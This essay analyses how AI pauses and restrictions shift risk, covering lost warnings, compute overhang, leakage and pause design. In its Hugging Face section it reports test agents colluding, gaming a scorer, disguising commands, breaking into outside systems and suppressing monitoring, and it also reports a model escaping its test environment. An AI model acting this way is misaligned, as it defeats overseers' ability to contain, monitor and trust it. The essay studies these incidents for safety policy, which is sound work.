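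The restriction may also have mattered less than either side supposes. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the same flaws without Mythos. If so, defenders outside Project Glasswing lost less by waiting, but attackers also needed a model like Mythos less than supporters of withholding it assume.

### Measuring whether defences are keeping up

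The number of flaws defenders find is a poor measure of progress, because it rises as the models used to find them improve. A better test would be to run the same model, with its safeguards off, against copies of real organizations' networks every few months. If it succeeded less often, defences would be improving. AISI could do a small version of this by installing current updates on Zero Energy and running GPT-6.2 Astra again.

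To account for the spread of the capability, researchers would have to test the best open-weight model available on each date as well as the fixed model. If the open-weight model's success rate rose while the fixed model's fell, the capability would be spreading faster than defences improved. Researchers would also need to include human and automated defenders, allow for further training and better tools, and estimate how many people were willing and able to attack.

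Software makers could also report how long it takes for a published fix to be installed on most users' machines, and AI companies could report blocked attempts at misuse along with successful ones. If successful misuse fell while attempts held steady or rose, that would suggest safeguards were holding back a danger that still existed.

Researchers could not learn from any of these measurements what defenders would have done without the head start. To estimate that, they could compare Project Glasswing's partners with similar organizations that had no access to Mythos Preview, and count how many serious flaws each group still had when GLM-5.3 came out. They would have to adjust for Anthropic's choice of partners, since organizations that maintain critical software may already have been better at repairing it.

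## Warnings and adaptation lost when early harms are prevented

Defenders who see few attacks may put off repairs, and something similar can happen with other AI dangers. A limited early failure can reveal a problem people had overlooked, or persuade them to act on one they already knew about. If a safeguard prevents that failure, people lose the warning and may be unprepared for a later, larger danger.

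A restriction can do harm by postponing adaptation, the adjustments that companies, governments and ordinary people make as they live with capable AI. It can also damage its supporters' credibility if nothing bad happens and the restriction then seems needless.

### The cost of a lost warning

Suppose an early incident has a 30% chance of prompting measures that cut the probability of a later catastrophe from 20% to 12%. If the incident happens, the expected later risk is

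0.30 × 12% + 0.70 × 20% = 17.6%.

If a safeguard prevents the incident and nothing else provides the warning, the later risk stays at 20%, so the safeguard has displaced 2.4 percentage points of risk.

The loss is smaller when other warnings are coming. If two such incidents each have an independent 30% chance of prompting the measures, there is a 51% chance that at least one does, and the later risk is about 15.9%. Preventing one of them raises that risk by about 1.7 percentage points.

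If the later catastrophe would kill a billion people, 2.4 percentage points amount to 24 million expected deaths, more than almost any early incident would cause. This seems to justify governments letting the incident happen only if it would stay small and people could not learn about the danger without suffering from it. If the incident had about a 3% chance of growing into the catastrophe itself, the benefit would be gone.

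### Getting the warning without the harm

An AI developer can learn from an agent's failed escape attempt, as long as the developer keeps records and somebody reads them. Suppose that requiring developers to disclose such near misses had a 60% chance of prompting the measures in the example. The later risk would be 15.2%, lower than if the incident happened without the disclosure rule. Letting the incident happen as well would reduce the risk by only about one more percentage point.

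Tests can provide information too. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models a developer that does not know how dangerous its finished AI is and tests it each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth. The probability of failing a test equals the remaining risk, so a very dangerous system fails repeatedly. The tests cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, but they still improve the expected outcome because the developer can launch sooner after good results and wait longer after bad ones. Bostrom adds that this works only if decision-makers are willing to let the results change their plans.

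That condition is the main difficulty. A test or a near miss may reveal as much as a disaster does, yet prompt less action.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 partly tests whether real harm prompts protection. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym. Each agent, a copy of a model working on its own task, had to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, and many had impossible tasks.

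Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal service for downloading software (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden data without solving their tasks, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained it. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

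OpenAI had received a harmless warning weeks earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and also saw forbidden internet access. The leaders who responded to a related security problem on July 5 did not know how significant these findings were. They had the affected service rebuilt, and the tests resumed. Agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11, and OpenAI's alarms did not catch the wider activity until July 19. OpenAI also had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

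OpenAI had much of the necessary information from the near miss but failed to act on it. After the break-in, the company called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

### What changed afterward

OpenAI changed its practices within weeks. It locked away the model most responsible and paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release. It also began requiring reasoning monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In late August, the company's largest planned training run was still on hold.

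The break-in was only part of the cause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the pause covered two weeks of training and that OpenAI described the changes as more than a reaction to the incident. OpenAI had also concluded that its upcoming Astra model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that in July OpenAI had dissolved its preparedness team, which owned those rules.

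Other organizations found similar problems in their own tests. *'Warning shots' for AI*, a timeline by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its models had intruded on real companies. AISI reported 19 unauthorized actions against real targets, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's three cases were already in its records, so a rule requiring developers to search their logs could have uncovered them without a break-in at Hugging Face.

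Politicians responded quickly but have passed little. Two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, House members unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, citing the incident, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation. OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment and incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

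By early December, none of the three serious bills on frontier AI before Congress had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would give the government emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. The companies in the nonbinding White House accord agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

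It is hard to say how much of this the incident caused. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) dates a House bill on reporting dangerous capabilities to June 25, before the break-in. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people familiar with a bipartisan Senate bill said its main motivation was an Anthropic researcher's resignation.

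In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading and endangering the public. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to declare the company a public nuisance, order it to change its practices and make it give up profits from those practices. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable." OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified.

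According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, about two thirds of the warnings had stayed inside the company.

### What did not change

The agents' tendency to cheat is a separate problem from the weak isolation that let them out. Researchers warn in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. A developer that only improves its security controls could see fewer break-ins, and so fewer warnings, while its models keep the same aims. OpenAI says it is also training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorized instructions.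 But Boone reports that, according to the complaint, the company disclosed in early October that agents working inside it had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

Outside investigators still depend on a developer's cooperation. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove nonpublic information from their report. Their investigation did not cover the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. They acknowledged considering whether their report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but they stood by their conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators need to be able to do for a thorough inquiry, including running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching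 the training data.

The next warning may be harder to see. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents tried to fool the scoring program by disguising some of the commands they ran. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra argues that future agents could also hide their tracks from people, and that companies could cover up the problem. Cotra is therefore unsure whether another warning this clear will come in time.

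### Which incidents prompt action

Several earlier incidents had little effect. According to *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026), Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese state hackers had automated 80% to 90% of the work in several attacks. The main response in Washington was a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. Between December and February, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records, which also drew little reaction. In April, Anthropic disclosed in a 244-page document that Mythos Preview had escaped from a test environment and posted on public websites.

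The Mexican attack appears to have done far more damage than the one on Hugging Face, so the amount of harm does not explain the difference in attention. The essay suggests that the Hugging Face incident drew a response partly because the AI companies stressed its importance and because it made a better story. If presentation matters this much, a well-publicized near miss could prompt more action than a harmful incident that few people hear about. However, this is one writer's reading of a handful of cases, and the OpenAI models had also shown more advanced hacking skills than the models in some earlier incidents.

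Other industries provide clearer examples of lasting rules. In 1937, a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. The next year, Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them, and American law still requires this. In 1974, a United Airlines crew narrowly avoided hitting high ground on the approach to an airport near Washington. The airline warned its own pilots, but no system passed the warning to pilots at other airlines, and six weeks later a TWA jet crashed in the same place, killing all 92 people on board. The United States then created a confidential system through which pilots report near misses.

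Rules can also come before an accident, as when scientists adopted guidelines on recombinant DNA. These cases don't show how often accidents lead to lasting protection, because people tend to remember the accidents that changed something. To estimate that, a researcher would have to count all the serious accidents in an industry, including those that led to nothing.

### Postponed adaptation

People adapt to AI partly by using it. Banks learn which frauds it makes easier, courts decide who is liable for an agent's actions, and software companies learn to repair flaws faster. Carlsmith worries that AI progress that builds up during a restriction could harm a civilization that has not adapted to it.

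A pause delays only people's experience with stronger models. Existing models stay in use, and people can keep adapting to them. The delay does harm only if AI development then catches up so quickly that institutions have less time to adjust to each model.

Restricting access to a model can avoid some of this loss. Through Project Glasswing, defenders gained experience with Mythos Preview before the public could use anything similar. But they learned mainly about software flaws. A similar program would teach much less about, for example, how an economy copes when agents replace office workers.

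### Lost credibility

If governments pause AI development and no disaster follows, some people will conclude that there was never any danger, whether or not the pause is what prevented it. They may then resist a later pause that matters more. Karnofsky similarly expects that others would treat a pause by Anthropic as a false alarm.

Suppose a later pause would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 12%, and governments have a 50% chance of agreeing to it. The expected risk is 16%. If an earlier pause that seemed pointless lowers that chance to 25%, the expected risk rises to 18%. The early pause has to prevent enough harm, or allow enough safety research, to offset that two-point increase.

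Carlsmith also warns that badly judged restraint could cause a backlash or polarize opinion without making AI safer. He still thinks people should build the ability to restrain AI development so they can use it if the evidence of danger gets stronger.

### Bostrom's list and the objections to it

Bostrom's paper lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. In a posted reply, one reader called most of them straw men and answered many individually. The table shows each point beside the reader's answer, or a dash if there was no specific answer.

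| How a pause could backfire | The reader's objection |
|---|---|
| It comes too early, looks pointless and makes people less willing to pause later | Perhaps true in 2023, unlikely in 2026 |
| Bad rules and paperwork crowd out real safety work | This is a failed pause |
| Work goes underground or moves to less careful developers or less cooperative countries | This is a failed pause |
| An exemption for national security pushes AI into the military | This is a failed pause |
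| Countries cheat on an agreement or accuse each other of cheating | This is a failed pause |
| Calls for a pause fail, no catastrophe follows, and people stop listening to warnings | – |
| The campaign highlights AI's strategic value and intensifies rivalry between countries | – |
| A recession makes people pessimistic and increases conflict | The economy does not depend on such advanced AI |
| People remain exposed for longer to dangers that stronger AI could reduce | Stronger AI may add more risk than it removes |
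| Enforcement requires a powerful apparatus that moves society toward totalitarianism | Controls on nuclear material and chemical weapons have not done this |
| Chips and methods accumulate, and society has not adapted when progress resumes | A real pause would stop both, and people are already adapting to existing AI |
| The campaign radicalizes some people and polarizes opinion | – |
| AI companies and officials close ranks and sideline safety researchers | This is already happening |
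| A temporary pause becomes permanent | A realistic pause would end when the world agreed to end it |

Even if these outcomes are called failed pauses, a government deciding whether to attempt a pause has to consider how likely each one is and how much harm it would do, because it cannot guarantee success. However, a list of possible failures does not show that going ahead would be safer. Bostrom gives no probabilities for the 14 outcomes, and he mentions that even an unsuccessful campaign could increase funding for safety research.

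The paper as a whole has drawn stronger criticism. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads it as mostly favoring a rush to superintelligence, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom considers the interests of people alive today, many of whom would die of age or illness while waiting for medical advances that superintelligence might bring. He does not address which timing would minimize existential risk, and says that finding the best timing overall would require considering other factors too.

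Bostrom is open to some pauses. He suggests that developers move quickly toward AGI and then be ready to slow down once they have the actual system to study, before they put it to full use. He also finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause for as long as its lead lasts, because this needs no enforcement apparatus and ends once a competitor catches up.

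## How timing and design change the displaced risk

Most of a pause's potential benefit comes from safety research. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by less than five percentage points if nobody learns anything from it. If developers move their research compute to safety work for that year and then resume at their old pace, the probability falls from 75% to 15%.

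### What a month of delay buys

During a month of delay, safety research adds knowledge that reduces all later hazard by the same fraction. The current model also stays in use for another month, which adds state hazard. The delay pays when

*m* × *A* > *w*,

where *m* is the safety knowledge gained in the month, *A* is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and *w* is the current model's monthly state hazard.

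At the start of the scenario, a developer that uses its usual 5% of compute for safety gains 0.086 of knowledge a month. With 1.386 of cumulative hazard ahead, a month of delay removes about 0.119 of hazard and adds only 0.002. Delay helps less as models grow more capable, because waiting gets more dangerous and less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. Another month of delay removes more hazard than it adds until month 15.9. Gan's formulas imply that in month 17, it would remove about 0.06 and add 0.18.

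The benefit also depends on what developers do with their chips during the pause:

| Use of compute during the pause | Speed of learning | Probability of catastrophe after a 12-month pause at the start | Delay stops paying after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it serves customers | Half the usual speed | 57% | Month 14.8 |
| The usual 5% goes to safety | Usual speed | 40% | Month 15.9 |
| Research compute also goes to safety, 55% in total | 2.16 times the usual speed | 15% | Month 16.7 |

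The 57% comes from applying Gan's formula, and the other figures are Gan's own. Eleven times the safety compute only about doubles the speed of learning, because Gan assumes that half of normal learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half rises with the square root of the compute spent on it. The first half includes, for example, what developers learn from studying models already in use.

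The assumed speed of learning comes from a judgment by the AI Futures Project, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of that group, is less hopeful about what can be achieved in a year. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says that solving alignment will probably take more than a year, and that human researchers without AI help would probably need more than a decade. Developers might have to stop and restart training several times. If a model hides its aims, they also have no visible errors to correct.

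### When a later pause works better

Under Gan's basic assumptions, pausing immediately is at least as good as pausing later. Waiting could be better if stronger models made safety research more productive, or if lessons from weak models did not carry over to strong ones. Gan tested both possibilities for the pause that moves research compute to safety.

If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, an immediate pause is still best. If half of the earliest knowledge loses its value by then, the best time to start the pause is month 2.1, but the gain from waiting is negligible. If both are true, the best time is month 9.2. Pausing then leaves a 27% probability of catastrophe, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

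The start date therefore matters less here than whether early knowledge lasts. Fading knowledge alone raises the risk that remains after an immediate pause from 15% to about 31%.

The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, because strong AI models could make that time more valuable by helping with alignment and governance. It objects to fixed limits on research compute partly because most of the added time comes while models are still weak. In Gan's calculation, a threefold increase in productivity does not justify waiting unless early knowledge also fades, although a larger increase might. Gan's model omits a practical danger of waiting. The AI Futures Project points out that a government that plans to pause later may change its mind, or may agree that AI has reached the chosen milestone only after it has passed more dangerous ones.

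### When safety research disappoints

In Gan's model, if safety research achieves nothing, two restrictions that cause the same maximum delay can have opposite effects on the probability of catastrophe. A year's pause at the start still lowers the probability slightly. A permanent cap on capability research at 7.7% of compute also delays development by up to a year, but it raises the probability by 5.4 percentage points because the developer spends more time at every level of capability, including the most dangerous ones.

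Setting a minimum age for the models that companies use for AI research does worse. The AI Futures Project suggests about nine months. Gan tested a 21-month minimum, which uses the full year of permitted delay, and found that it raises the probability of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing. An old model is furthest behind the frontier when progress is fastest, so the rule slows development most near the end, when the state hazard is highest.

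Gan then compared the rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. Each set put the probability of catastrophe at full speed at 75%. Limits that reserved compute for safety and customers lowered that probability by 15 to 71 percentage points, and a pause with safety research lowered it by 21 to 68. The age limit did anything from raising it by 12 points to lowering it by 36. So a government that does not know how productive safety research will be has reason to prefer rules that start such research early.

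### Restricting chips as well as training

Longer restrictions can leave a larger overhang of unused compute. The AI Futures Project warns that an international agreement could leave behind such "dry tinder," and that progress could be very fast if the agreement collapsed.

*Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, is about an agreement that starts around 2030 and lets the world's compute grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

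These figures are sensitive to how strongly research speed depends on compute. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so 100 times as much compute makes research 10 times as fast instead of 25 times. Even then, a year of progress would take about five weeks.

Forethought examines Plan A, an agreement set out in *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. To deal with the idle compute, the countries enter what *AI 2040* calls "a regime of mutually assured compute destruction."

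Under this arrangement, each country could destroy the data centers that the other builds after the deal. New American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving codes from China, and new Chinese chips would need codes from the United States. Each country would also build its new data centers within the other's reach. For example, the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that either could seize or destroy the other's chips without attacking the other's home territory. If the deal failed, the world would have roughly as much compute as it had before the deal.

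Forethought doubts this would work. If an intelligence explosion takes only days, inspectors would have to detect cheating and governments respond within hours. The cheating country could disable the kill switches in advance, send troops to defend its data centers, and use millions of expert-level AI agents to look for weaknesses in the inspections.

A government might also be unwilling to punish a cheater. The fear of retaliation, which discourages a first strike in nuclear deterrence, would here discourage punishment, because the government would lose its own data centers too. To stop the cheater from rebuilding, the government would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could build new ones, which by then might account for most of the economy. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval. That would make the threat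 more credible, but a false alarm could ruin both countries.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the high cost is intentional, because countries should destroy compute only to prevent something worse. He accepts that a government might hesitate if it thought a rival's plan was probably safe, and that it might be wrong about that. But he thinks the world would be better off than in an unrestricted race, because people would have had several more years to understand AI.

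Suppose an agreement has a 30% chance of collapsing, and a collapse with all the new chips intact would raise the later risk by 20 percentage points. The overhang then adds six points to the later risk on average. If there is an even chance that governments would destroy the chips in time, it adds three.

Governments could avoid much of this problem by limiting chips from the start. Forethought leans toward banning new data centers and chip factories while allowing methods to improve slowly. If an agreement to do this collapsed, countries would need time to build more compute. Adding chips later would also be easier than persuading countries to destroy chips they had already paid for.

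Kokotajlo considers this a reasonable alternative, but sees three drawbacks. Nobody can uninvent a new method. New designs may break existing alignment techniques, whereas larger versions of familiar models are probably only slightly riskier. Plentiful compute also lets developers use safer but less efficient designs, such as models that reason in text people can read. Forethought adds that new methods would leak to secret projects more easily than chips would.

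A chip limit also has to cover enough of the world. Leahy and Alfour argue in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation* that if the United States banned new data centers, developers could still build dangerous systems in existing ones or in other countries.

The case for limiting chips is strongest when a restriction on AI development is meant to last many years. A commenter on *ai 2040 plan a*, a forum post about the scenario, criticized a proposed shutdown of AI development that would let chip factories keep expanding. The commenter preferred to have fewer chips and factories and to ban research on more efficient chips, so that restarting would take as long as possible. The AI Futures Project considers destroying compute less important for a shorter restriction in one country.

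### Lifting limits gradually

Developers do not have to use all their accumulated chips when a pause ends. Compute quadruples in a year in Gan's model, so after a 12-month pause a developer can return to its old pace with an eighth of its compute instead of half. After a two-year pause, it would need about 3%. To prevent a catch-up, a regulator would have to enforce the lower share for the rest of the period.

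The 15% result assumes this kind of return. Gan also calculated a 20% probability of catastrophe if the developer pauses in month 1.5 and then goes back to spending half its compute on capability research. By Gan's formula, the later start accounts for less than one percentage point of the difference, so most of it comes from the faster return. When safety research works, moving slowly through the dangerous levels gives researchers time to learn. A developer that keeps to its old pace also avoids the extra step hazard that rushing might cause.

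However, the slower return gives rivals more time because the developer never makes up the 12 months. Lifting limits gradually therefore reduces the danger from overhang but can increase leakage if rivals face no limits.

Customers also lose value because of the delay, and they lose more if spare compute goes to safety. In Gan's most cautious version, developers put all their compute into safety for a year and then divide it between safety and a small amount of capability research. This leaves a 2% probability of catastrophe, but customers receive no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. A less cautious version lasts 7.5 months and then gives customers 39% of compute. They lose 4.1% of the five-year value, and the probability of catastrophe is 8%.

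### Binding all developers

A limit that covers every serious developer removes most of the danger from leakage, and it can also last much longer. The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could gain years or even decades, compared with about a year if the United States acted alone. But more chips accumulate during a longer agreement, so a remedy for leakage can make the overhang worse.

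Such an agreement requires intrusive verification. Under Plan A, countries would declare their AI chips, let rivals inspect their data centers, and publish what happens in their research clusters, including training methods. Data centers that serve customers would remain private. 80,000 Hours reports that about 99% of the compute useful for AI is in large data centers that countries could declare, and that verification equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new one. The larger burden is that companies would have to give up trade secrets and governments would have to let a rival inspect some of their most valuable facilities.

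Secret projects could use the remaining 1% or so of compute, but Kokotajlo argues that they would progress slowly if AI research needs a lot of it. If research needs so little compute that a secret project could build superintelligence within two years, the large developers could probably do it within months, and the world is already in greater danger than most people think.

Publishing all research also helps weaker developers catch up. Forethought thinks this would let more companies and countries start an intelligence explosion, and each might fear that another would start first. China would have more compute relative to the United States and would know the same methods. If the agreement then failed, China could be more likely to win the race and gain lasting control over the world. Forethought still expects Plan A to reduce the risk of AI takeover by much more than it increases this danger.

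Enforcement also concentrates power at home. An official who decides which models are safe can punish a company the government dislikes. The AI Futures Project considers a uniform limit on compute harder to abuse than case-by-case safety judgments, because bias in an assessor's judgment is difficult to prove. Kokotajlo suggests that a court or a congressional committee should oversee the president's decisions.

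These demands make a broad agreement difficult to reach. Plan A estimates a 5% to 20% chance that something like it will happen. If it does, Kokotajlo still sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

### Stating conditions for resuming

A pause can end on a fixed date or when developers meet a safety condition. A fixed date makes the length of the pause predictable, but the danger when it ends depends on what researchers have learned by then. A safety condition limits that danger but leaves the length uncertain. It also makes the purpose of the pause clear to the public, so the pause may seem less pointless if no disaster follows.

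Gan examines a rule under which the industry-wide chance of catastrophe must never exceed about 5% in any month, and no model may arrive more than 12 months late. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard is 57 times the limit, so researchers have to halve it about 5.8 times. If they used all available compute at the fitted rate of learning, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole task about 17 months.

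Development may last 30 months under the rule, which is 18 months at full speed plus the 12 months of delay. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can fulfill both promises. A practical policy needs higher productivity because developers also need compute to build the models. The best policy Gan found works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value.

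If the safety limit takes priority, the delay grows. Under Gan's version of the rule, it lasts 25 months if safety research is half as productive as assumed and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Both are much longer than the year or so that Chinese developers might need to catch up. The AI Futures Project says the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. American developers would then resume because of a rival's progress, whether or not they had met the safety condition, and they would have unused chips.

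Someone also has to judge whether developers have met the condition. The AI Futures Project proposes outside assessors with the same access as employees, and gives an example limit of 1% existential risk per company per month. It calls this limit "enormously high" and compares it with American aviation rules, which allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Companies would press assessors to lower their estimates, and assessors could also make mistakes.

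### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers can reduce the later danger from misuse by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. In earlier experiments, filtering left much less latent capability than safeguards added after training. Developers have to make this choice early, because once they have trained a model on the material, they may have to train a new one to get the same benefit.

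Suppose a model's weights have a 30% chance of becoming public, and its full capability would then add five points to the later risk. Safeguards that only block use leave an expected increase of 1.5 points. If filtering removes four fifths of the danger, the expected increase falls to 0.3 points, but doctors and biologists lose some useful help.

The difference between blocking and removal also matters for an international agreement. Forethought proposes that AI models worldwide refuse to help countries find weaknesses in the verification system. A government with the weights of a capable model could strip out this refusal before using the model to cheat. But developers could not easily remove the underlying knowledge, because inspectors would need much of it to improve their defenses.

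### The choices compared

| Restriction | What it displaces | What reduces that | What the remedy costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training runs | Chips accumulate and allow a sudden advance later | Limit chips too, or arrange to destroy new ones if the agreement fails | Less compute for customers and safety; destruction could ruin economies |
| Pause that ends all at once | Developers rush through dangerous levels | Keep capability research at a reduced share of compute | Benefits arrive later, and unrestricted rivals gain time |
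| Limit on one company or country | Development moves to rivals | Bind all major developers | Intrusive inspections, shared secrets and powerful enforcers |
| Pause with only an end date | Development may resume before it is safe, and the pause may look pointless | State safety conditions for resuming | The delay may have no clear end, and assessors may be wrong or biased |
| Safeguards on a finished model | A latent capability may get out later | Filter the training data | Some useful knowledge is lost, and the choice must come before training |

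### A combined example

Suppose, as in the opening example of two routes, that an early danger has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a later one has a 20% chance if the world survives the first. With no restriction, the chance of surviving both is 72%.

A restriction removes the early danger. The overhang it creates adds three points to the later risk, and less careful rivals add four. Safety work during the restriction takes away six. The later risk becomes

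20% + 3% + 4% − 6% = 21%,

so survival rises to 79%. The restriction has displaced some risk, but much less than it has removed.

All these figures are assumptions. The table shows what happens if the same restriction has a different design or less success:

| Case | Overhang | Rivals | Safety work | Later risk | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | – | – | – | 20% | 72% |
| Restriction as described | +3 | +4 | −6 | 21% | 79% |
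| Safety work achieves nothing | +3 | +4 | 0 | 27% | 73% |
| Safety work achieves nothing and nobody limits or destroys the new chips | +6 | +4 | 0 | 30% | 70% |
| The restriction binds all developers but lasts longer | +5 | 0 | −6 | 19% | 81% |

If safety work achieves nothing, the restriction still helps slightly, because the later risk stays below the 28% break-even point. If nobody also deals with the new chips, the restriction does more harm than good. Binding all developers gives the best result here, even though the longer restriction adds to the overhang.

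The size of the early danger also matters. If it had only a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of survival without a restriction would be 79.2%. The restriction that raised that chance by seven points in the main example would then lower it slightly, to 79%.
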